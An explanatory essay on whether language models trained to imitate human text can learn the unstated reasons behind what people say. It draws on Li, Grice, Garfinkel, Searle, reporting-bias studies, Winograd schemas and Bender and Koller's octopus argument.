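# Why copying human conversation may not teach a machine why people say what they say

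## What is the argument against learning conversation by copying it?

Chatbots learn to converse mainly from transcripts, which record what people said but not their thoughts or surroundings. A system that learns to reproduce transcripts can give fluent replies, but researchers disagree about whether it also learns why people reply as they do. Jiwei Li's dissertation *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with an exchange in which A asks whether B is going to the party and B answers, "Sorry, I have an exam tomorrow."

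B's answer does not mention the party, but A learns from it that B will not be there. Li spells out the steps that A has to supply: a person with an exam tomorrow has to prepare for it, a person who has to prepare is busy, and a busy person cannot go to a party. The list leaves out that the party is tonight (an exam tomorrow would not rule out a party next week), that B still has some preparing to do, and that B's remark is an answer to the question and not a change of subject. In the 1970s the philosopher John Searle analysed a very similar exchange, in which one friend suggests going to the cinema and the other replies that they have to study for an exam. Searle needed ten steps to get from the words to the refusal, and several of them concern what counts as a cooperative reply.

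Philosophers call what B conveys here an implicature, which is something a speaker communicates without saying it and the listener has to infer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives almost the same example, in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she replies that she has to work. Barb's reply is a harder test for a machine than B's, because a crude system could guess B's refusal from the word "sorry" alone. To infer that Barb isn't going, Alan has to combine her words with his own question, the assumption that she is responding to it, and some background knowledge. If he had asked what she was doing today, she could have used the same sentence to convey only that she was going to work.

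B intends A to understand that B is not coming. This intended meaning is distinct from the reason for the utterance, which consists of the beliefs, aims and circumstances that led B to say this to A in this setting. If B had finished revising days ago and disliked the host, B might give the same answer, with the same intended meaning, for a different reason, and the two transcripts would match word for word.

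### How a system learns replies from transcripts

Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour. In conversation the recorded behaviour is the next reply. The system assigns a probability to every possible reply given the conversation so far, and training raises the probability of the reply that a person actually gave. Li writes the conversation so far as *x* and the reply as a string of words *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each one conditional on the conversation and on the words before it:

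$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this quantity, known as the loss:

$$J = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

After A's question, an early version of the system might give "sorry", the first word of B's reply, a probability of 0.2. It might then give "I" 0.5, "have" 0.4, "an" 0.25, "exam" 0.1 and "tomorrow" 0.5. Ignoring punctuation, the probability of the whole reply is the product of these numbers, 0.0005, or one chance in 2,000, and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 7.6. Training slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers to make the recorded words more likely. If "exam" rises to 0.2 while the other words stay the same, the probability of the reply doubles to 0.001 and the loss falls to 6.9. The whole procedure consists of repeating such adjustments over millions of exchanges.

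The loss depends only on the probabilities a system gives to the recorded words. One system might predict "exam" because it represents, in some form, that exams keep people at home. Another might predict it because the word often appears near "sorry" and "tomorrow". If both give the recorded words the same probabilities, the loss on that example doesn't favor either system.

Researchers first applied this method to open-ended conversation on a large scale with sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that read one string of words and produce another. *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) describes two such models. Each reads the conversation one word at a time and condenses it into a list of numbers. It then uses these numbers to produce a reply one word at a time, taking each word it produces as input for the next. One model was trained on about 30 million words and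 symbols from an IT helpdesk's chat logs, and the other on 62 million sentences from film subtitles. On subtitles kept out of training, the second model had a perplexity of 17, meaning it was on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely ones. A simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous four, had a perplexity of 28.

These transcripts left out even more than most transcripts do. Vinyals and Le removed common names, numbers and full web addresses from the helpdesk logs. The subtitles did not clearly mark who was speaking, so they treated each sentence as a new character's reply to the one before. The helpdesk model could still guide a user through a problem with remote access to a company network until the user reported that it worked. But in their abstract, Vinyals and Le described their training target as "the wrong objective function".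 They argued that people talk to exchange information and achieve something over many turns, and that predicting the next line does not capture that.

### From dialogue to text at large

Today's conversational systems start from a base model, a language model trained only to predict each word, or fragment of a word, from everything before it in a document of any kind. The formula is the same except that it has no *x*. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) calls this the fundamental training objective of modern language models. It is still imitation, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives the formal equivalence between next-word prediction and behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded choice at each step. Here the expert is whoever wrote the text, and the choice is the next word. Unlike Li's transcripts,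 the training documents include text that spells out what speakers leave unsaid. People at a party do not explain to each other that exams need preparation, but study guides do, and novelists write down what their characters are thinking.

Developers then put the base model through post-training, which Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, divides into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes its objective as the same as in the earlier training. Preference tuning collects people's judgements of which of the model's own answers are better, and pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In the third kind, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program tests the answer, for instance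 by running code the model has written, and the model becomes more likely to produce what passed. Reinforcement learning in general rewards outcomes instead of training the model to match recorded behaviour. Verma sums up the three kinds as teaching form, taste and judgment respectively.

Only the last two add information that a transcript lacks, and both build on a great deal of copying. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, despite the attention reinforcement learning receives, next-word prediction remains the dominant part of how language models learn from people. An objection to pure imitation therefore applies most directly to base models, and to later systems to the extent that their abilities also come from copying.

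### Li's argument in six steps

Li submitted the dissertation *Teaching machines to converse* in 2017, according to Stanford's library record, and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in January 2020. The earlier date matters because Li was criticising sequence-to-sequence models of the kind that Vinyals and Le had built. Most of the dissertation tries to improve these models, with a different objective to discourage dull answers, a stored profile to keep a speaker consistent, and experiments in which a system learns from a teacher's feedback. The argument about why people say what they say takes up a few sentences in the closing chapter, among the problems that Li leaves to others. Li reports no experiment that tests it.

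1. People omit what they expect their listeners to know.
2. What they omit includes what makes the remark sensible.
3. So transcripts lack the reasons for what people say.
4. An imitator has only the transcripts to learn from.
5. So it learns what people say and not why they say it.
6. Without knowing why, it does not understand the conversation.

The first two steps are claims about human beings, and the party exchange makes both plausible. B doesn't explain that exams need preparation, because A already knows this, but without that knowledge B's answer would seem unrelated to the question. Li makes the general point that speakers rarely mention common sense because they take it for granted. The fourth step is true by definition of a system that only imitates. It stops being true once people or programs start rewarding the system's answers, although a reward may show only that an answer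 was good, without showing what made it good.

The sixth step goes further than Li, who concludes only that pure imitation is "not an optimal way to understand human communications". This implies that a better method exists, but imitation could still work fairly well. Other researchers have made the much stronger claim that no system can learn to understand language from text alone. Li never says so, and another passage in the same chapter points the other way. Li writes there that labelling every chain of reasoning by hand would be unrealistic, so the field needs a model that "automatically learns these implicit reasoning chains" from a massive amount of training data. Li must therefore think that the data contain some trace of the chains.

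Most of the disagreement is about the remaining move, from the third step to the fifth. Transcripts lack the reasons for what people say in the sense that nobody states them. The fifth step follows only if transcripts also lack any evidence from which a learner could infer those reasons. Much of what people know was inferred from records that don't state it.

In the party exchange, some of the evidence is in the next line. A will probably say something like "Good luck, another time then", and an imitator has to predict that line too. Suppose one system treats B's answer as a refusal and gives A's response a probability of 0.5, while another misses the refusal, predicts "Great, see you at eight", and gives the actual response a probability of 0.05. Their losses are 0.7 and 3.0, so training pushes the second system towards treating the answer as a refusal, although no one in the transcript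 called it one.

A defender of Li's argument can reply that this pressure is easy to satisfy. "Good luck" follows "exam" so often that a system could learn the pairing without learning anything about evenings, preparation or parties. This reply is good for a single exchange, but it weakens as the exchanges become more varied, because the pairing predicts poorly when B says that the exam was yesterday, or that it is tomorrow but B is coming anyway. The party example cannot settle how far varied text forces a learner beyond such pairings, which is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

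### General background and particular circumstances

People leave two kinds of reasons unstated, and the argument is not equally strong for both. General background is common-sense knowledge that nearly everyone shares and so rarely states, such as that exams need preparation and that a person cannot be in two places at once. Particular circumstances are the facts of one speaker and one occasion, such as that B has an exam tomorrow, that the party is tonight, that B has not finished revising, and whether B would have enjoyed going.

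Li makes much the same distinction between two obstacles for conversational systems. The first is that the records contain little information about the setting. Most large collections come from Twitter, online forums or film scripts, and they seldom describe where the speakers are or what they feel about each other. Reading even hundreds or thousands of a person's public messages falls far short of knowing that person. The second obstacle is that speakers leave out the common sense that connects the circumstances to their words. Even with a full description of the setting, including the place, the people and the date, a system could still be unable to see why the conversation went as it did.

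Exams make people stay in, cancel plans, borrow notes and complain of tiredness in a very large number of conversations, so a learner that sees many of them has many chances to learn this general background. A particular person's circumstances do not recur in this way. Suppose a collection of transcripts contains A's question 100 times, and 60 people say yes, 25 say they have to work and 15 say they have an exam. The probabilities that minimize total loss are exactly 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. A system that reaches them has correctly learned how people in general answer the question, but it cannot tell which of the 100 people have an exam until they mention it. A larger collection would only make the three percentages more precise.

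A person reading the same transcripts couldn't tell either. If not knowing B's calendar meant failing to understand conversation, then anyone who overhears strangers on a train would fail too. A is better placed than the overhearer because A knows B and can ask.

The film-subtitle model of Vinyals and Le gives an early, rough example of the difference. It answered correctly that a cat cannot fly and has four legs, although film characters rarely have occasion to discuss either matter and most of the test questions did not appear in the training data. It also answered that a spider has three legs. These few published samples are weak evidence that the model had picked up general background knowledge, partly because a yes-or-no question is easy to get right by luck. Its answers about itself were inconsistent, since it answered that it was a lawyer when asked for its job and a doctor when asked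 what it did. Presumably the subtitles included characters who could truthfully have given each answer, but the model had no job, so no fact about itself could have favoured one over the other.

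## What do people leave unsaid when they talk?

In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the sociologist Harold Garfinkel describes a classroom exercise on how much people leave out when they talk. Students wrote down an ordinary conversation on the left side of a sheet of paper and, on the right, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about.

One student reported a conversation in which he told his wife that Dana had put a penny in a parking meter that day without being lifted. The right-hand column explains that Dana is their four-year-old son, that the husband was driving him home from nursery school, and that the boy had always needed lifting to reach the slot. The wife then asks whether he took Dana to the record store. Only the right-hand column shows how her question follows from his remark. The penny in the meter means that he stopped the car while Dana was with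 him. She already knew that he had been to the record store, and she wants to know whether he went there before or after he fetched Dana. He replies that he took Dana to the shoe repair shop, so she learns that he went to the record store before fetching him.

The students filled in the left column quickly but found the right one much harder. Garfinkel kept asking them to be more accurate and more distinct. Finally, he told them to assume that he would know what the couple had talked about only from a literal reading of what they wrote. They gave up and complained that the task was impossible. Every explanation they added also relied on things unsaid, so more time would not have helped. The note about the boy's reach makes sense only to someone who knows that drivers pay for parking at a meter, and a sentence about meters would need another about why cities charge for parking.

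The exercise supports the first two steps of Li's argument. The couple omitted what each expected the other to know, and without it the wife's question seems unprompted. But the students put a great many of the missing items into words and failed only to finish the list. Garfinkel concluded that people who understand each other share a set of methods for recognizing what a speaker is doing with a remark, rather than matching lists of facts.

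In a second assignment, students asked friends and acquaintances to clarify ordinary remarks, without hinting that the request was unusual. *Researching the Real World* (Harvey, 2012) includes adapted versions of four of their reports. In one, a woman told a student in her car pool that she had had a flat tyre. When the student asked what she meant, she looked stunned, then answered with hostility that a flat tyre is a flat tyre. In another, a man asked a student how his girlfriend was feeling. When the student asked whether he meant physically or mentally, the man dropped the subject and soon asked whether the student was sick. In a third, a man greeted a student with "How are you?" and the student asked whether he meant health, money, school work or peace of mind. The man went red and said he had only been trying to be polite.

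These are selected anecdotes, so they don't show how many friends answered patiently. But they suggest that people think listeners have a duty to fill the gaps, since the friends reacted as if the questioner were insulting them or ill. The friends also explained almost none of what they had left unsaid. When asked directly to explain, the woman with the flat tyre only repeated her words.

### Working out the refusal

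The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the standard account of how listeners do this work. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that conversations are usually joint efforts with some accepted purpose, however loose. The cooperative principle tells each speaker to contribute what that purpose requires at that point. More specific rules, which Grice calls maxims, fall under it:

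- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners assume that a speaker is following the principle even when the words alone seem to fall short of it, so they work out what the speaker must think for the remark to be a proper contribution. When one person says that their car is out of petrol and another replies that there is a garage round the corner, the reply is relevant only if the second person thinks the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, though they say neither.

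Grice's general pattern, applied to the party, gives A the following argument:

1. B has said that B has an exam tomorrow. Taken literally, this does not answer the question.
2. Nothing suggests that B has stopped cooperating. B has not declined to answer, for example.
3. So B must regard the exam as relevant to whether B is going.
4. The exam is relevant if B thinks it rules out the party. That is a reasonable thing to think, because the party is tonight, exams need preparation, and B cannot prepare and be at a party at once.
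5. B knows that A can see this, and knows that A knows that B knows it.
6. B has done nothing to block the conclusion, such as adding "but I'll come for an hour".
7. So B intends A to conclude that B is not coming.

Most of these steps would be the same in any conversation. Only the fourth depends on facts about exams and parties. Grice lists five things that a listener relies on: the meaning and reference of the words, the cooperative principle with its maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the fact that both participants have all this and know or assume that they both have it. A transcript records only the words and the part of the context that consists of earlier words. The rest is part of what the computer scientist Walid Saba calls the "missing text".

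The fourth step has a gap. B's remark would also be relevant if B meant to come but leave early, or wanted A to offer help with revision. Kasmirli (2016) notes in *Conversational Implicature* that Grice's approach has dominated work on the subject but faced numerous objections. A well-known one, pressed by the philosopher Wayne Davis, is that the cooperative principle rarely singles out one conclusion. Grice concedes part of this, allowing that the list of possible explanations may be open and what the speaker conveys correspondingly vague. In practice, A takes the remark as a refusal because people who answer an invitation by mentioning an obligation are nearly always declining. Relying on knowledge of this habit makes the listener depend even more on things unsaid, as Li's second step requires, but the habit is also the kind of regularity that a large collection of transcripts records.

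Grice separates implicatures that depend on the occasion from those that a form of words normally carries. For example, saying that a man is meeting a woman this evening normally implies that she is not his wife or sister, whoever the man is. A learner could pick up this pattern from the phrase itself, but it could not learn from the sentence about the exam alone that B is refusing, because the refusal depends on A's question.

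Grice also does not claim that listeners consciously work through the argument. They may grasp the conclusion intuitively, as long as an argument could replace the intuition. So a machine that reached the right reading without those seven steps would not be doing worse than A for that reason alone.

### Common ground and the Background

The fifth item on Grice's list, that both parties have the knowledge and assume the other has it too, became a separate subject of study called common ground. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines common ground roughly as what everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes, where everyone also believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Accepting is weaker than believing, so two people can treat a host's doubtful anecdote as common ground during dinner.

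The extra layers of belief affect what people say. Suppose A has heard about the exam from B's sister, but B doesn't know this. B will then mention the exam, although A already knows about it. If they talked about it yesterday, B can say "Tomorrow, remember?" without mentioning the exam. What B leaves out depends on what B thinks A knows, and B can be wrong about that.

The psychologist Herbert Clark, in *Using Language* (1996), divides common ground by its source. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community; two nurses, for example, each assume the other knows what a night shift involves. Personal common ground comes from what two people have done together or told each other. The general background in Li's argument is the most widely shared communal knowledge, and much personal common ground consists of particular circumstances. But the knowledge shared within many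 communities falls between the two. What nurses or chess players leave unsaid among themselves is obscure to outsiders, but it recurs across thousands of their conversations, so a learner with enough of them has repeated chances to pick it up.

To maintain personal common ground, speakers constantly have to keep track of what they have told each person they know, as the linguist Stephen Levinson points out in *Natural Forms of Purposeful Interaction among Humans*. Someone who loses track bores people at parties by repeating old news.

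Everything described so far could in principle be put into sentences, but John Searle argued that some of what understanding requires could not. In "Literal Meaning" (1978), Searle imagines ordering a hamburger, with instructions about the ketchup and relish, and receiving it sealed in plastic so hard that only a jackhammer could open it. The restaurant has not filled the order, although the customer neither mentioned plastic nor thought about it. Adding "no plastic" to the order would still allow a hamburger a mile wide. Searle concluded that even the literal meaning of a sentence determines what would satisfy it only against a background. In *Intentionality* (1983), this "Background" consists of abilities and practical know-how, such as knowing how restaurants work and how to eat, rather than further beliefs. It could never be stated in full, because people would need the Background to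 apply each new statement.

Searle's argument generalizes Garfinkel's endless second column, and it has the same limit. Much of the Background can be stated when someone needs it. Searle states the rule about plastic to make his argument, and a customer who had once received such a hamburger could mention the rule when ordering the next. Recipes and contracts include a great deal that diners and friends leave unsaid. Searle's argument rules out a complete list drawn up in advance, but no child learns to order food from such a list, and a trained neural network doesn't store what it has learned as a list of statements. The impossibility of the list therefore doesn't settle whether written language gives a learner enough to acquire the relevant abilities.

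### How listeners account for a remark

Grice and Searle worked from invented examples. Conversation analysts record real talk and study what each remark does at its place in the sequence, but they too treat the question of why someone said something as central. Wallis and Edmonds (2019), in *How Language Works & what machines can do about it*, summarise the field's findings as three possible outcomes for a remark. If it is the expected next move, such as an answer after a question, nobody notices it. If it is unexpected, the listener tries to account for it by working out why the speaker said it. If the listener cannot account for it, the speaker risks a sanction, from loss of interest to open abuse.

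An example from the linguists Suzanne Eggins and Diana Slade shows how hard listeners try to make sense of what they hear. One person asks what is floating in the wine, and the other replies that there aren't any other solutions. Most readers soon find a story that connects the two lines, and hardly anyone concludes that the reply makes no sense. Perhaps the cork would not come out, so the second person pushed it into the bottle, and it is now floating in the wine.

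The example shows how strongly people expect a reply to have a reason, but not that they find the right one, since the reader knows nothing about the speakers and made up the cork. Listeners this willing to supply reasons will also supply them for a machine that had none, so a conversation that seems sensible to the human in it is poor evidence about what produced the machine's replies.

A machine can still exhaust the listener's patience. Wallis and Edmonds reproduce a conversation between a judge and the program that won the 1995 Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. The judge asks how the program's morning was, and it replies that this is a pity. The judge asks for an explanation by saying "I'm sorry; what's a pity?", but the program reacts only to the first two words and accepts them as an apology. Within a few more turns, the judge is swearing at it.

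To understand why someone made a remark, the listener often has to guess what will follow it. In an example of Levinson's, Nelson asks Clara what she is doing, and she answers "Not much." If she had taken the question at face value, she might have said that she was doing homework. Instead, she guesses that an invitation is coming and makes it easy for him to offer it. He then asks whether she wants a drink, and she says yes. The same opening could have led to a request for help with cleaning, and she would then have lost her evening because of her answer. Levinson describes this as reconstructing a plan from its first step, and stresses that the form of a sentence seldom determines its purpose. "Can we lift this?" may be a request for permission, an offer to help with a suitcase or a question about weight.

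A written record of the words omits some of the evidence that listeners use. In a consultation that Wallis and Edmonds quote, a patient asks the doctor to confirm that the treatment won't affect having children. The doctor is silent for three seconds. The patient then says "it will?", and the doctor confirms it. Without the pause, the patient appears to change their mind for no reason. Levinson reports that the usual gap between turns is only 100 to 200 milliseconds, and that people hear a delay of more than half a second after a request as reluctance. The doctor did not leave anything unsaid in the sense of Li's first step, since the silence conveyed the answer, but a plain transcript would omit that silence.

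People do sometimes state their reasons when a listener has trouble without them. Levinson estimates that listeners ask for repair, with words such as "huh?" or "what?", about once every 80 seconds in any language. Many speakers respond by only repeating themselves, but some explain. In Garfinkel's example, the wife asks why her husband stopped at the shoe repair shop, and he tells her that he bought shoelaces. Li's third step, that transcripts lack the reasons for what people say, therefore does not hold for every transcript.

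### Counting what text leaves out

Counting can partly show how much people leave unsaid. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) introduced the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how often things happen, or are true, and how often text mentions them. The paper counted words and phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
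|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

If these counts reflected how often things happen, people would commit murder about four times as often as they breathe and be late 15 times as often as they are punctual. Similarly, phrases such as "her eyes" or "my eye" occur about 390 times as often as the same phrases with "spleen", although nearly everyone has both.

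The individual numbers are rough, because "was late" also matches "it was late", said of an evening, and "breathed" misses "breathing", which is far more common. A comparison with accident statistics is more reliable. In the United States in 2006 there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Quirks of phrasing could not explain a reversal that large.

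Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two pressures on speakers: Grice's maxim of quantity, which discourages people from telling others what they already know, and the wish to be interesting. (Grice was unsure about the half of the maxim that forbids saying too much, and thought that relevance might have the same effect.) The two pressures can favor different facts. People often mention that someone has brown hair, because they care what people look like, and "brown hair" outnumbers "red hair" in the web text by 594,997 to 382,989. But red hair is so much rarer in life that it is still heavily overrepresented in the text. People also leave out unusual facts that nobody cares about, such as a scratch on the left arm. Li's first step therefore describes only one of several causes of omission, and it has exceptions.

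Whether text mentions a thing rarely or never matters a good deal to the argument about imitation. A phrase that occurs 24,000 times in a trillion words is rare, but a learner still meets it 24,000 times. The counts show that text is a bad guide to how often people breathe, but not that a reader would fail to discover that they do. Gordon and Van Durme suspect, however, that some basic knowledge is never stated. One of their examples, that people do and say things for reasons, is close to Li's subject. They also describe how such knowledge can be inferred from what people do say. Someone who complains that both their legs hurt presupposes that a person has two legs, and someone who reports that a dropped glass didn't break implies that dropped glasses usually break.

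Training a system to predict text pushes it to reproduce reporting bias, because its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the proportions in the text. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested the language models of the time. The models estimated common but seldom mentioned actions, outcomes and properties better than raw counts would, so they had generalised beyond what the text spelled out. But they also overestimated very rare events, which amplified part of the bias.

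Colour is a useful test case because people mostly mention it when it is unexpected. For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Cory Paik and colleagues collected people's judgements of the colours of 521 common objects and compared them with the colours associated with those objects in text and by language models. The models' associations were closer to the distorted ones in the text than to the human judgements. Models also trained on images did better, as one would expect if the text caused the errors.

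But images don't help where the captions have the same gaps. Someone who posts a photograph from a stadium is likely to write "at the game today!" and very unlikely to state how many people are standing behind the field. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath et al., 2026) examined the training data of three vision-language models, OpenCLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, which learn from pictures paired with text. Too few captions dealt with counting, spatial relations, time or negation, and the models performed poorly at these. More data of the same kind or larger models did not produce the skills by default, but annotations written specifically to record the tacit information did help. The three models are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so the result is only weak evidence of what those systems can do. It does show that a gap in what people report can persist however much they report,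 and that people will fill it if asked to describe what a picture shows.

### Omissions that depend on the listener

The omissions that Gordon and Van Durme measured are systematic. Millions of writers leave out the same expected facts for the same reasons, and their text predictably overrepresents what is surprising or valued. A learner can correct for this kind of bias if it has another source to compare with, or if it can use the indirect evidence that presuppositions provide. The general background in the fourth step of A's argument is an omission of this kind.

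The sociologist John Heritage, in *Garfinkel and Ethnomethodology* (1984), describes how people who turn down an invitation usually explain why, while people who accept seldom do. B's answer is typical of refusals in that it states an obstacle and leaves the refusal itself unsaid. Transcripts of invitations therefore include reasons for staying at home more often than reasons for going out, even though people who accept have reasons too.

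Particular circumstances go unsaid much less regularly, because the speaker adjusts to the listener. B might say only "You're joking" to a flatmate who has watched B revise all week, but explain to a new colleague that the exam is at nine in the morning and that B has two chapters left to read. The circumstances are the same, but the second transcript contains far more of them. Talk between people who know each other well is thus the least informative kind for an outsider, while a writer on a public forum, who can't tell who is reading, has to explain more. How much is missing depends partly on where developers collect their transcripts, but no general rule about human conversation would let a learner restore what B left out for the flatmate.

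Li's first step also does not cover reasons that the speaker hides. If B's real reason is that B dislikes the host, B leaves it out so that A will not find out. Common ground does not help A here, because A does not know about the dislike. A may work it out later from B's manner or a third excuse in a row, but that evening A has the same sentence about an exam that a machine would have.

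## Can the missing reasons be worked out from the words alone?

Li's fifth step, that an imitator learns what people say and not why they say it, fails if a learner can infer the unstated reasons from the words. Several researchers have argued that no learner can do this in principle, however much text it has. Others have replied that no learner could predict text well without inferring them. The two sides often have different kinds of missing information in mind: general background, the objects that words refer to, or what one speaker intended on one occasion. An argument about one of these may prove little about the others.

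### Compression and the missing text

Walid Saba's *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding* (The Gradient, 2021) rejects learning from text altogether. Speakers could spell out their thoughts in full, but people have settled on saying the minimum and leaving listeners to fill in the rest, which Saba calls the "missing text". Ordinary speech is therefore a compressed version of thought, and understanding it means uncompressing it. Learning requires the opposite, since mathematicians have shown that, in a precise sense, a system can learn from a set of examples only if it can compress them into something shorter. Saba concludes that machine learning and language understanding contradict each other.

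*On the Winograd Schema* (Saba, 2019) makes an earlier, stronger version of this argument. It argues that ordinary language is already optimally compressed, so a learner would have nothing left to compress and could not learn it. But an optimally compressed message would be unpredictable, because the sender would have left out every predictable part. Ordinary text is quite predictable. Even Vinyals and Le's early film-subtitle model narrowed the next word down to the equivalent of 17 choices.

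The 2021 version treats two kinds of compression as one. A speaker shortens a single message by relying on what the listener knows, while a learner shortens its description of millions of messages by finding what they have in common, including the knowledge the speakers relied on. If 10,000 people in a collection turn something down by mentioning an exam, the learner needs less space to store once that exams keep people at home than to store each exchange separately. It can then use that regularity to fill in what the next such message leaves out, which is the uncompressing that Saba thought learning could not provide.

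A good compressor may therefore have to model whatever produced the data, even if that cause does not appear in the data. The moon does not appear in a table of high tides, but the shortest program that could print a thousand years of the table would need the period of the moon's orbit in some form. It would not need to represent the moon as a ball of rock, because a compressor needs only what helps to predict the record, which may be much less than a person would know about the cause.

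Saba also offered a test case that statistics supposedly could not handle. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small", "it" refers to the suitcase, but replacing "small" with "big" makes "it" refer to the trophy. Pairs of sentences like this, in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to, are called Winograd schemas. Saba argued that the two sentences are "statistically equivalent" because opposites such as "small" and "big" occur in the same contexts equally often. A system would also have to learn separately about sentences with "bag" or "briefcase" in place of "suitcase", and "although" in place of "because". Saba estimated that it would need to see roughly 40 million variations.

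In 2018, Trinh and Le had already tried a statistical method, replacing the pronoun with each candidate in turn and using a language model to calculate which version was more probable. Saba predicted that this would not scale. In 2020, OpenAI applied the same kind of comparison to GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text. It got 88 percent of the original Winograd schemas right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the sentences had been in its training text, but OpenAI found that leaving them out lowered the score by less than three percentage points. Models with extra training on similar sentences had already passed 90 percent in 2019. Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, titled their later review of the contest *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

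The estimate of 40,000,000 was wrong for two reasons. First, equal counts for "big" and "small" do not make whole sentences equally probable, because people who write that something did not fit call it too big much more often than too small. Second, a neural network represents words as lists of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists, so much of what it learns about suitcases carries over to bags. The relation between size and fitting is basic background knowledge, and ordinary text turned out to contain enough evidence of it.

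### The octopus on the telegraph line

A better-known argument comes from Bender and Koller (2020), who claim in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, cannot learn meaning even in principle. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey, such as getting someone to open a window. Those intents are about something outside language, so a system that has only the marks has nothing to connect them to. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates their view to an older distinction between what an expression means in every context and what a speaker means by it on one occasion. Bender and Koller hold that a system can learn neither from text alone.

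They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who chat through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict how one of the castaways will reply. One day it cuts the cable and replies in that castaway's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then the other castaway sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how to improve it. The octopus does not know what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends the kind of praise that used to follow similar messages. Finally, a bear attacks and the castaway asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus has no useful reply.

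Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current systems give sensible advice, but most have had post-training, so their success does not directly answer an argument about form alone. The octopus, however, had very little to read. It intercepted the chat of two people who both knew what a coconut was and had no reason to explain it. A base model is also trained on botany textbooks and survival guides, which explain such things to readers who don't already know them. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of form is irrelevant, since no amount of it contains the link to the world. Their reply works against adding more of the same chat, but less well against adding text that describes at length how the objects behave.

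One reply to them is that not all meaning requires a link to the world. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts, which they call its conceptual role. On this view, knowing what "exam" means is largely knowing how exams relate to studying, marks, nerves and cancelled plans. Someone can know all this without having seen an exam, and many words, such as "justice", have no object to point to. They conclude that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, but that finding out requires examining how the models' internal states relate to each other, because the nature of the training data can't settle the question.

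Their reply suits general background particularly well, because "exams need preparation" is a relation between concepts. An octopus that had intercepted ten thousand invitations could learn that people who mention an exam tend to stay at home and ask the next day how the party was. It still couldn't pick out an exam paper in a photograph. But Li's complaint was about not seeing why an exam is a reason to miss a party, and for that, relations between concepts matter more than recognizing an exam paper. Conceptual role doesn't help with particular circumstances, such as whether B has an exam tomorrow.

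Other researchers considered the question open. In their chapter on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts and colleagues found no definitive reason why foundation models could never understand language, but they did not think it obvious that the models could.

### What assertions can and cannot pin down

In their second example, Bender and Koller argued that a system that had read all the Java programs on GitHub, but had never seen one run, could not be expected to run one. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, in which programmers write down what result a piece of code should give. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get some meaning from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them as tests.

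Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out the most that such statements could teach. They imagine a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets the right answer. Sentences such as "this cat is the cat that Mary owns" are rough equivalents of these answers in ordinary language. The learner succeeds if it can assign each expression an internal representation and then tell, from the representations alone, whether two expressions have the same value in any given context.

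The learner always succeeds in a language where every expression keeps the same value everywhere, such as simple arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each equals the given expression, and uses the position of the first match to stand in for the expression's value. "2+6" and "4+4" get the same position, so the learner treats them as equal without counting anything.

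The result is different when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small programming languages, each with its own secret number, which may be infinite. A program in the language checks whether a finite number *n* is less than the secret one. If the secret number is infinite, the answer is always "true". Suppose the learner has asked about values of *n* up to 1,000 and the answer was "true" each time. The secret number could be infinite or it could be 1,001, and the two languages differ for every larger *n*. The same problem remains whenever the learner stops asking, so no finite number of questions is enough.

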